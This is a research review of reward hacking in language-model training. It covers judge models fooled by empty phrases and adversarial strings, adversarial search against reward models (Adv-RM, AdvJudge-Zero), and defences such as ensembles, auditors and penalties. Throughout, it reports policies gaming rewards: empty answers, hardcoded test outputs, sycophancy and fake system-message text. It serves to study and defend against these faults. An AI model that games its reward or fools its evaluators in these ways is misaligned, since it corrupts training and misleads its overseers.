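| Average | 12.6 | 1.9 | 40.4 | 66.8 | 11.6 | 50.9 |

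Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge couldn't solve it, almost eliminated false positives in mathematics. For the 7B model, this change alone lowered the average false positive rate to 1.9%, close to the 1.1% that Multi-sub RM reached after training on 160,000 examples. It helped the 72B model much less on NaturalReasoning, so solving the question can't fully explain the false positives.

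Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out when judging mathematics, but they didn't measure how many correct answers a judge then rejects. Some of these rejections seem unavoidable. If the reference answer is "B" and the response gives the wording of option B, the judge can't tell that they match without the question. Zhao and colleagues also warn that open-ended answers often can't be judged without the question.

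Reasoning with five votes more than tripled the 7B model's average, from 12.6% to 40.4%. Results on the three mathematics benchmarks fit the idea that the judge is solving the questions. With reasoning, the 7B model accepted empty responses to 88% of the easiest questions, 52% of the middling ones and 4% of the hardest. The 72B model and both Llama models show the same ordering with reasoning, but under the standard prompt only the 72B model does. A judge told to think step by step may well work out the answer to an easy question, find that it matches the reference and approve the empty response.

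The effect on the overall rate varied by model. Adding reasoning and votes lowered the 72B model's average, and on AIME it cut Llama 3 8B's rate from 82% to 8%. The experiment changed the reasoning and the number of votes together, so it can't separate their effects. Voting may explain part of some increases, because it reinforces whichever verdict a judge already favours.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) provides separate evidence that seeing the question leads a judge to form its own answer. The judge had to spot errors without access to the source text. It flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. These false negatives presumably rose because the judge was comparing correct answers with its own mistaken ones.

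### Newer judges, new phrases and training

Zhao and colleagues tested judge models from 2024 and 2025. *AdvJudge-Zero* repeated the test with the same ten phrases on Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5. It reports the share of questions on which at least one phrase fooled the judge, rather than the average per phrase. That share was 79% to 98% for the 30B model, depending on the benchmark, and 83% to 98% for the 4B model. For Master-RM, it never exceeded 0.02%.

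Nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* shows that recent judges often accept a different kind of failed work, patches with real code that doesn't solve the problem. Across 35 coding agents, GPT-6 Sol accepted a median of 40% of failed patches and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 66%. Failed patches from more capable agents were accepted more often. Training a judge to reject empty openings doesn't teach it anything specific about these patches.

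New empty phrases are also easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to their English phrases. GPT-4o marked one result, "Let's do this step by step.", as correct on half of the GSM8K questions. A filter that blocks known phrases would therefore offer little protection. The team tested the new phrases on GPT-4o but not on Master-RM. A broader automated search later found some strings that Master-RM wrongly accepts.

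Gupta and Joshi point out that Master-RM's developers tested it only offline, on fixed responses. The developers never repeated the collapsed training run with Master-RM as the judge. Its low error rates are still encouraging, because a trick spreads in training only if it earns more reward than honest attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a policy didn't adopt a trick that worked half the time, because honest answers earned more reward. A phrase that fools Master-RM 3% of the time would be useless on questions the policy can often solve, but it could earn more than honest attempts on questions the policy almost never solves.

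## Training a second model to find a reward model's mistakes (Adv-RM)

Master-RM's extra training examples targeted a fault that its developers had already seen. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech that automates the search for faults. It trains a second model to write bad responses that a reward model scores highly, then uses those responses to retrain the reward model. The researchers designed it for open-ended requests, which have no reference answer.

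### Scores learned from preferences

Reward models for open-ended work usually output a number instead of a verdict. Developers train them on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people preferred one response and rejected the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores determines the probability that people prefer the first:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(R(x, w) − R(x, l)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t)

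Here x is the prompt, w the preferred response, l the rejected one and R the score. Training minimises the average of

L = −log σ(R(x, w) − R(x, l))

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13.

Only the gap between two responses' scores matters, so there is no natural pass mark and no direct equivalent of a false positive rate. The corresponding error is a worse response outscoring a better one. These errors become more likely during reinforcement learning, because the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the reward model's training pairs. Developers often limit this drift with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point.

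### Averages and penalties for disagreement

Before Adv-RM, a common defence was to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared using the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score a response at 2 and a fifth scores it at −3. The mean is 1, the lowest score is −3, and the mean minus half the variance is −1. If all five models score the response at 2, all three methods give 2, even if the response is bad.

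Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the "true" reward and trained groups of five smaller ones on its preferences, a quarter of which they flipped to imitate human disagreement. They first tested best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the two cautious rules prevented reward hacking, but the mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

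Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and got less encouraging results. They found that reward models differ more if their pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, also uses different random seeds. On a summarisation task with best-of-n selection, a single reward model chose summaries that beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one of five with separate pretraining reached 90%.

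Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors, and policies exploited them. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and omitted numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

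Later work has made ensembles cheaper. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of their weights between members, or that average the members' weights into one model. Neither approach removes shared errors, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that the scores alone can't reveal them. In a simple case of their analysis, each model's error is the sum of a part c common to all J models and a part u of its own. Then

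variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u) ÷ J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) ÷ J

Adding models shrinks only the second term of the first equation, and c doesn't appear in the second equation. If both variances are 1, five models have an expected disagreement of 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 even if the common error's variance rises to 100. Detecting the common error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

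Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five scoring models to choose among 32 answers to each school arithmetic problem. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. No weighting or penalty clearly beat the plain mean on this measure, but the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could detect only large differences.

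### How the adversary earns its reward

Adv-RM uses disagreement to find bad responses instead of penalising it during policy training. Its adversary is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that reinforcement learning trains to score well with the target reward model, R1, and badly with a second one, R2. Both scores are on a scale where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For each response y to prompt x, the adversary receives

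R1(x, y) − λR2(x, y), if R1(x, y) > T(x)

R1(x, y) − C, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for responses to that prompt from the model that the adversary started as. The constant C is large enough that a response below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

With λ at 10, a response that clears the threshold with scores of 1.5 from R1 and −2 from R2 earns 1.5 + 20 = 21.5, while one with scores of 1.5 and 1.4 earns 1.5 − 14 = −12.5. Once a response clears the threshold, the adversary gains ten times as much by lowering R2 by one point as by raising R1 by one point. The large λ therefore also steers it away from responses that both models rate highly but to different degrees. For example, scores of 6 and 2.5 are as far apart as 1.5 and −2, but earn only 6 − 25 = −19.

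Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses that the adversary writes during training if they pass two tests. A response must score above T(x), and its value of R1 − λR2 must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses (a z-score above 1.96). If R1 and R2 have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses, the standard deviation of R1 − λR2 is about 9.2, so the response with a value of 21.5 passes with a z-score of 2.3.

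In a synthetic test where a larger reward model replaced human judgement, 93% of the attacks succeeded. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the response above average but the larger model scored it in roughly the bottom 2.5%. The success rate fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% when R1 and R2 had equal weight. It fell to zero without the threshold, presumably because the adversary could then earn its reward by writing text that both models scored badly.

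Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement this way because it tracks quality only when the disagreement is large. On ordinary responses, its correlation with the larger model's score was −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise to the reward. On the adversary's responses, the correlation was −0.70. Two models trained on the same preferences differ slightly on familiar text for reasons that have little to do with quality, but when they differ greatly, one of them is probably making a serious mistake. The search may account for part of the stronger correlation, because it rewards the adversary for text that R2 scores badly.

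### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the top reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each response, judged 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people considered worse.

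| Target | Adv-RM | Policy trained too long against the target | Synonym swaps (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

With 50 pairs per method, the difference between 83% and 79% could easily be chance, but Adv-RM's lead over the other methods is unlikely to be. Each target model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other.

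Language models were less reliable than people at recognising the bad responses. For the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, Llama 405B rated the adversary's response worse in only 24% of pairs, compared with 83% for people. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial text may fool judges too.

### Retraining on what the adversary finds

Each adversarial response becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response is an ordinary response to the same prompt with an above-average score from the target. No person labels these pairs, so the method depends on the filter to keep good responses from being marked as rejected. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and then train a new adversary against it. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded.

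This test is adaptive because each new adversary searches for faults in the hardened model. But Bukharin and colleagues retrained only their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, not the three leading models they had attacked.

In the set-up with human preference data, policies trained with the hardened reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic set-up, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. Llama 405B, another language-model judge and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron evaluated the policies in the human-preference set-up. The adversary had fooled that Nemotron model, and Llama 405B had missed most of those attacks, so these evaluators may have overlooked some reward hacking.

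Retraining cost little accuracy on ordinary pairs, as the RewardBench scores show.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Harder chat | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Safety | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Reasoning | 89.4 | 90.7 |

The small overall gain is weak evidence of improvement, because Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep. Still, the table suggests that the hardened model hadn't become worse at ranking good responses.

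The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. An ordinary run trains one reward model (32 GPU-hours) and one policy (192). Each round of Adv-RM adds another reward model and an adversary that takes as many GPU-hours to train as the policy.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse in the synthetic set-up. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's responses are too alike. Once the adversary has found one trick that works, training does little to push it toward others, so extra examples mostly show the same trick and the reward model may overfit to it.

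*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that training on one kind of manipulation often gives limited protection against others. The researchers trained reward models on typing errors, word swaps chosen to raise the score, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. Combining all four generally worked best. It cut the success rate of typing-error attacks from 93% to 63%, but only reduced that of attacks that swapped in plausible words from 99% to 97%. These attacks were allowed many rounds of edits, up to 512. The benefit in policy training was modest. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a judge preferred the policy trained with the hardened reward model in 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 43%.

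### When both reward models are wrong

Adv-RM can't find a bad response that R1 and R2 both score highly, because its objective steers the adversary away from such text. A bad response with scores of 1.5 and 1.4 earns −12.5, the same as a good response with those scores. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The reward model may therefore still have faults that it shares with R2, even though the attacks fail after two rounds.

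Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with an auditor. This small classifier reads the target's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. A "hacker" model learns to raise the target's score without alerting the auditor, while the auditor learns from the hacker's latest responses and from old ones that had escaped it. The auditor's examples of good work are human-preferred responses that also pass a task-specific check. In the final policy training, the reward is

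R × A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. On high-scoring responses, good work kept about 80% of its reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

Beigi and colleagues compared the auditor with earlier methods on two kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy, which means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming, which means making tests pass with tricks such as hardcoding the expected outputs. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

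| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Mean of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on the hacker's responses reduced both kinds of hacking more than Adv-RM did, which suggests that the hacker found more relevant faults. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker result to the biases that its two reward models share. The auditor reduced the two kinds of hacking by 7 and 14 points more than retraining did. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time repair, which a policy can eventually get around. However, they also freeze the auditor before the final policy training, so a policy trained for longer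 might get around it too.

### Repairs during policy training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a one-time repair to a reward model lasts. The researchers trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Without a defence, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The researchers collected 20 such habits and made about 15,000 new preference pairs, in which the preferred reply showed none of the habits and the rejected reply showed at least one. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and its original 30,000.

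The retrained reward model's accuracy on a test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against it again improved and then declined on an outside counselling benchmark while its reward kept climbing. Most of the habits the policy now exploited were new. This was a single round of retraining without a dedicated adversary, so it doesn't contradict Adv-RM's finding that hacking starts later. But it shows that a reward model can be trained on thousands of discovered exploits and still have others that a policy will find.

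Baldo and colleagues prefer to add penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and may describe one new habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller judge checks every response for the listed habits, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from that response's reward. Late in training, the average benchmark score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The same model wrote the penalties and marked the benchmark, but the gap was about as large when a different model, Kimi K3, marked it. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared, and it relies on a judge that a policy could also learn to fool.

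Other researchers update the reward model as the policy changes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the policy and training the reward model, so that the reward model stays accurate on the policy's current responses. *Cooper* (2025) updates both at every training step, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers. A rule-based checker confirms that the answers generated to be incorrect are wrong, and Cooper skips any example without a valid pair. *RLAnything* (2026) extends the idea to agents. Its reward model labels each step of a trajectory as good or bad and receives a higher reward when the label agrees with an overall estimate of the step's quality.

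Updating the reward model doesn't necessarily improve it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the policy and its evaluator may settle into a less visible form of reward hacking. Afrin and Shihab's proof suggests the same risk, because an evaluator that learns only from its own scores, or from those of similar models, can't detect an error they all share.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measured how much outside evidence helps. On 40 programming tasks, an automated search tried 16 changes to a program at each step and kept the one that a learned verifier scored highest. Against a frozen verifier, the search found an exploit within about 15 steps, and the true reward stayed at 0.178. When the researchers corrected the verifier with real outcomes after each round, the true reward reached 0.297 and was still rising after 250 steps. The corrected verifier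 scored the search's programs too low instead of too high. With a fully reliable verifier, the same search reached 0.869.

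## Balancing the kinds of adversarial example, and a test in training (AdvJudge-Zero)

Adding more adversarial examples stopped helping Adv-RM, perhaps because the examples were too alike. *AdvJudge-Zero*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, tests a remedy on judges of mathematical answers. The researchers sorted the examples into kinds and trained the judge on each kind equally often. They also trained policies on a judge's verdicts before and after hardening it, a test that Master-RM's developers had not run.

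### Strings alone and strings after a wrong answer

The researchers used software to find short, natural-looking strings that lead judges to accept failed responses. A language model could plausibly write such strings unprompted, so a policy might produce them during training.

In the harsher of two tests, a string replaces the whole response, as Zhao and colleagues' ten phrases did. The researchers tested six general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four benchmarks each. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that worked. This is an upper bound on the danger, because a question counts if any of hundreds of strings works, and a policy would have to write the string and nothing else. The median string worked on 30% of questions.

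Many of the strings also work on the same questions. For Llama 3.3 70B on the MATH benchmark, the top-ranked string worked on 33% of questions, the top ten together on 62%, and all 936 on nearly every question. Ten independent strings that each worked on 33% of questions would together have worked on 98%.

In the milder test, the response gives a wrong answer in a plausible sentence and ends with the string. Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built on Llama 3 8B, accepted the wrong answer with at least one string on 58% of questions. The figure was 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 23% for Qwen3-30B, and at most 8% for the other Qwen and Gemma models. Without the strings, the judges accepted no more than 2% of these wrong answers.

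When strings replaced the response, at least one worked against Master-RM on about 2% of questions from AIME and Multi-subject RLVR and on 9% to 10% of those from GSM8K and MATH. When strings followed a wrong answer, none worked on any of 200 questions. Master-RM's near-zero rate on the ten original phrases therefore understated its vulnerability, but its training did protect it against most strings its developers had never seen.

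Testing a judge against a short fixed list of phrases can be misleading. The ten phrases almost never fooled Omni-Judge, but at least one of the new strings worked on 96% or more of the questions in each of the three mathematics benchmarks.

### What filtering removes

Deleting suspicious strings is not a reliable substitute for retraining the judge. When the researchers dropped from their test set every string that contained formatting markers, role names, or words such as "answer" and "yes", Omni-Judge's false positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday word, sent as the whole response, made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of failed responses, depending on the benchmark.

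This filter is impractical because real solutions contain words like "answer". The researchers also tried a usable version that strips special markers and tidies the spacing before the judge reads the response. It didn't help Qwen3-30B, whose false positive rate went from 96% to 97%. They don't report the same test on Omni-Judge, where cleaning would probably help more because most of the damage came from formatting.

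### Equal exposure to nine kinds of string

The defence is LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each judge is trained on 10,000 examples. Half are correct answers, each consisting of the reference answer, usually after a short phrase such as "The answer is". The other half are labelled as wrong and split roughly equally among adversarial strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and adversarial strings inside a plausible sentence. Training took 24 minutes on one GPU for Omni-Judge and 8.3 hours on four GPUs for Qwen3-30B.

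For Omni-Judge, the researchers sorted 265 strings into nine kinds by simple surface features. One kind imitates chat formatting, and another imitates the heading that introduces the reference answer in the judge's prompt. The two largest kinds contain 230 of the strings, and the five smallest contain two each.

Plain sampling picks any of the 265 strings at random, so a kind with only two strings appears about 13 times in the 1,666 examples that consist of a string alone. Balanced sampling changes only this step of the training. It picks a kind first and then a string of that kind, so the same kind appears 185 times.

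Omni-Judge was trained only on strings that the search found with Llama models, and the test used 572 strings found with Qwen and Gemma models. The table shows the percentage of questions on which at least one of these unseen strings worked in place of the response.

| Omni-Judge's training | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject RLVR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 23 | 62 | 34 | 30 |
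| 265 strings, plain sampling | 2 | 15 | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| The ten phrases of Zhao and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 12 | 36 | 15 |
| 265 strings, balanced sampling | 2 | 14 | 7 | 17 | 10 |

Plain sampling cut the false-positive rate on the training strings from 99% to zero. On unseen strings, however, the average rate did not fall, and the rate on Multi-subject RLVR more than doubled. Nearly all of the false positives on that benchmark came from strings that imitate the reference-answer heading, one of the kinds with only two training strings.

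The ten phrases cover six of the nine kinds. Training on them worked better than plain sampling from 265 strings, so variety seems to have mattered more than the number of strings.

Balancing made almost no difference to the Qwen judges. Qwen3-30B's rate on unseen strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4% with plain sampling and to 0.6% with balanced sampling. The researchers attribute the similar results to the Qwen judges' training strings being more evenly mixed before balancing. Strings that imitate chat formatting made up less than 30% of those strings, compared with 44% for Omni-Judge.

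The choice of kinds matters too. The researchers tried grouping Omni-Judge's 265 strings automatically, first by the questions each string worked on and then by similarity of wording. Judges trained with equal exposure to these groups had false positive rates of 97% and nearly 100% on unseen strings, far worse than with no training. The researchers conclude that balancing helps only when the kinds reflect how the strings work. Two language models given only short definitions of the nine kinds sorted the strings almost exactly as the rules did, so the kinds are at least easy to reproduce.

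### Too few strings and too many

The researchers also trained Omni-Judge on smaller selections of 5, 10, 20 and 50 strings. They drew the 5-string selection from the five largest kinds and the 10-string selection from all nine. The table compares these judges with others, using percentages.

| Training strings | False positives on unseen strings | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 100 |
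| 5 | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 99.9 | 100 |
| The 10 that worked most widely, whatever their kind | 98.2 | 100 |
| All 265, balanced | 10.0 | 100 |

With five training strings, the judge became too strict and rejected about one correct answer in six. It had the lowest false positive rate in the table, so anyone comparing only false positive rates would have picked it. With 50 training strings, the judge learned to reject those strings but accepted at least one unseen string on nearly every question.

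The researchers blame the mix for the second failure, since 41 of the 50 strings came from two kinds, but that can't be the whole explanation. Plain sampling from all 265 strings drew an even larger share, 87%, from the two largest kinds, and that judge's false positive rate was only 32%, compared with 99.9%. The researchers trained only one judge per setting, so part of these swings may come from chance differences between training runs. They also chose ten strings as the best number using the same unseen strings that produced the 4% figure, so that figure is probably a little too low. When they repeated the sweep on a Qwen-based judge, the false positive rate stayed between 0.5% and 1% for all four selections.

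The right-hand column comes from the same easy recall test that Master-RM passed, where the correct answers are copies of the reference answer. The test is even easier for these judges because their training examples took the same form. It shows that five strings made the judge too strict, but it can't show that the other judges still accept correct answers in unfamiliar forms.

### Searching again after hardening

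The researchers then repeated the search and tried the 3,954 new strings on the hardened judges. At least one string worked against the balanced Omni-Judge on 12% of questions, compared with 31% for the plainly trained one. The Qwen judges' false positive rates were higher than in the earlier test, rising from 0.4% to 10.3% for Qwen3-30B and from 0.5% to 8.8% for a smaller Qwen-based judge. The new test used about nine times as many strings for the Qwen judges, which raises the chance that at least one works, but the earlier near-zero rates clearly overstated their protection.

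The researchers also ran the search against the hardened judges. None of the 50 attempts on Omni-Judge or the 807 on Qwen3-30B worked. On the smaller Qwen-based judge, 18 of 685 attempts worked, and 15 of those imitated the reference-answer heading.

This test is adaptive, but it provides little evidence about Omni-Judge. The researchers' search on Omni-Judge before hardening found only 35 strings that worked, each on a single question. Omni-Judge is known to be vulnerable to strings that other models write, and a search of its own likely outputs mostly misses them. The result for Qwen3-30B is stronger evidence, because the original search found many strings that worked on that model.

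### Training policies before and after hardening

The researchers then used Qwen3-30B as the judge in reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, as the policy. Each run lasted 500 steps with 16 responses per step, or 8,000 responses. They did ten runs with the original judge and ten with the hardened one on 500 problems from MATH, then repeated the experiment on GSM8K. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly rewarded at least 200 responses.

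| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs (of 10) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| False positives per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| False positives per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Precision of the judge | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy of the policy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Runs ending in very short responses | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

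A few very bad runs inflate the means. One GSM8K run had 5,629 false positives, more than all the other runs with the original judge on that benchmark combined. The medians better represent a typical run, and they fell by 76% on MATH and 80% on GSM8K.

Most of the false positives with the original judge were empty responses, which numbered 11,594 across the 20 runs, compared with 74 with the hardened judge. The hardened judge had therefore learned to reject a trick that was not among its training strings. Policies trained with the original judge also produced text that imitated chat formatting, much like some of the strings the search had found.

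In one collapsed run the researchers describe, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps but was writing empty responses by step 170. The judge wrongly accepted 216 responses over the whole run, about 200 of them empty. If nearly all of the roughly 5,300 responses after step 170 were empty, the judge accepted only about 4% of them. Such rare rewards may be enough to keep a policy writing empty responses once it no longer writes anything better. Hardening the judge removed most of the reward for empty responses, but two policies on MATH still degenerated into writing very short responses, although this earned them few false rewards.

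These runs also give some indirect evidence about recall. The reported false positives and precision for each GSM8K run imply that the hardened judge approved about 780 correct responses per run, compared with about 690 for the original judge, so it was not rejecting correct work wholesale. But the policies trained with it also solved more problems, so it may still have rejected a larger share of correct responses than the original judge did.

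All these counts depend on a rough check for correctness that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response, so a wrong solution that mentions the right number passes, and a correct answer in an unusual form may fail. The researchers treat the policies' accuracy figures only as a guide to direction.

The experiment is also narrow, since the main comparison uses one small policy and one judge, and both benchmarks are mathematical. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge had between 96 and 191 false positives, so none met the definition of a collapse. The researchers didn't train that policy with the hardened judge. This is one of only seven studies Gupta and Joshi found that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

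The runs don't test balancing either, because the hardened Qwen3-30B was trained with plain sampling. The researchers also trained policies against the original Omni-Judge and against versions hardened with plain and balanced sampling. But the small policy never produced the strings that fool Omni-Judge, and even the original version didn't cause a collapse.

### Why fixed tests mispredict training

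In the fixed test, at least one string worked against Omni-Judge on almost every mathematics question, but the policy trained against it didn't exploit it. General-Verifier is a judge that writes out its reasoning. Strings found with other models worked against it on less than 4% of questions on every benchmark, yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. It wrongly rewarded about half of their 8,000 responses. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier made up the missing answer in its reasoning and approved the response.

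In controlled experiments, Egashira and colleagues showed why a judge's error rate at the start of training can be a poor guide to how training turns out. They took a perfect checker for arithmetic problems and made it also accept any response that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly" as the word, the policy's accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. With "python", it fell to 0.6%. The first policy put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise normal solutions, while the second wrote program-like text and invented the program's output.

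Egashira and colleagues summarise the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over all responses that contain t

Here t is the trigger, such as a word, and A* is the advantage a response would get from the perfect checker. If responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, C is positive, and the policy usually plateaus when they are rewarded. If they tend to be worse, C is negative, and the policy collapses if they are common at the start. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to disappear. A lower error rate did not guarantee a better result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but produced worse policies.

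Using a perfect checker for one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, most policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Auditing the policy as well as the judge

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests whether an audit before training can predict which trick a policy will exploit first. It measures exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) supplied 13 of the 14 patterns Lyu and colleagues used. In that paper, a policy had discovered two kinds, empty symbols and gibberish, by itself.

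The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote the patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to write each pattern at a chosen rate, regardless of how often the judges accepted that pattern. Before each run, they used 4,000 responses to estimate how often the policy wrote each pattern and 471 problems to estimate the judge's acceptance rates.

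Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of those 12 runs, the pattern the policy exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two.

Lyu and colleagues then set up six runs in which exposure identified a different pattern than one of its two factors did alone. The table shows two of these runs, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge. With 256 responses per step, the calculation for the first row is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3.

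| Run and pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: claim that an advanced method proves the answer correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, from step 60 |
| A: claim that a theorem proves it, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B: claim that a theorem proves it, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, from step 60 |
| B: text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

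Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all six runs. The step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. For run A, this predicts about step 82, with a range of 44 to 153.

The first pattern the policy exploited never had an exposure below 1.9. If that threshold held elsewhere, a pattern that a hardened judge accepts 10% of the time would be dangerous only if the policy initially wrote it in about 7.5% of its responses. The threshold is at best a rough guide, because it comes from a small set of runs with one policy.

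A more accurate judge was not always safer. Lyu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned judge with the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original, but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, where each rewarded trick got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy problems.

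In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked a single pattern completely, as a perfect repair would. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This made no difference, and the policy first exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and then the policy exploited another pattern. Exposure predicted the new result in three of the four runs. Repairing one fault at a time helps little if the policy can reach others, which is a reason to train on many kinds of string at once.

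Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern later took over because the judge accepted it more often. Auditors would therefore have to repeat an audit as the policy changes.

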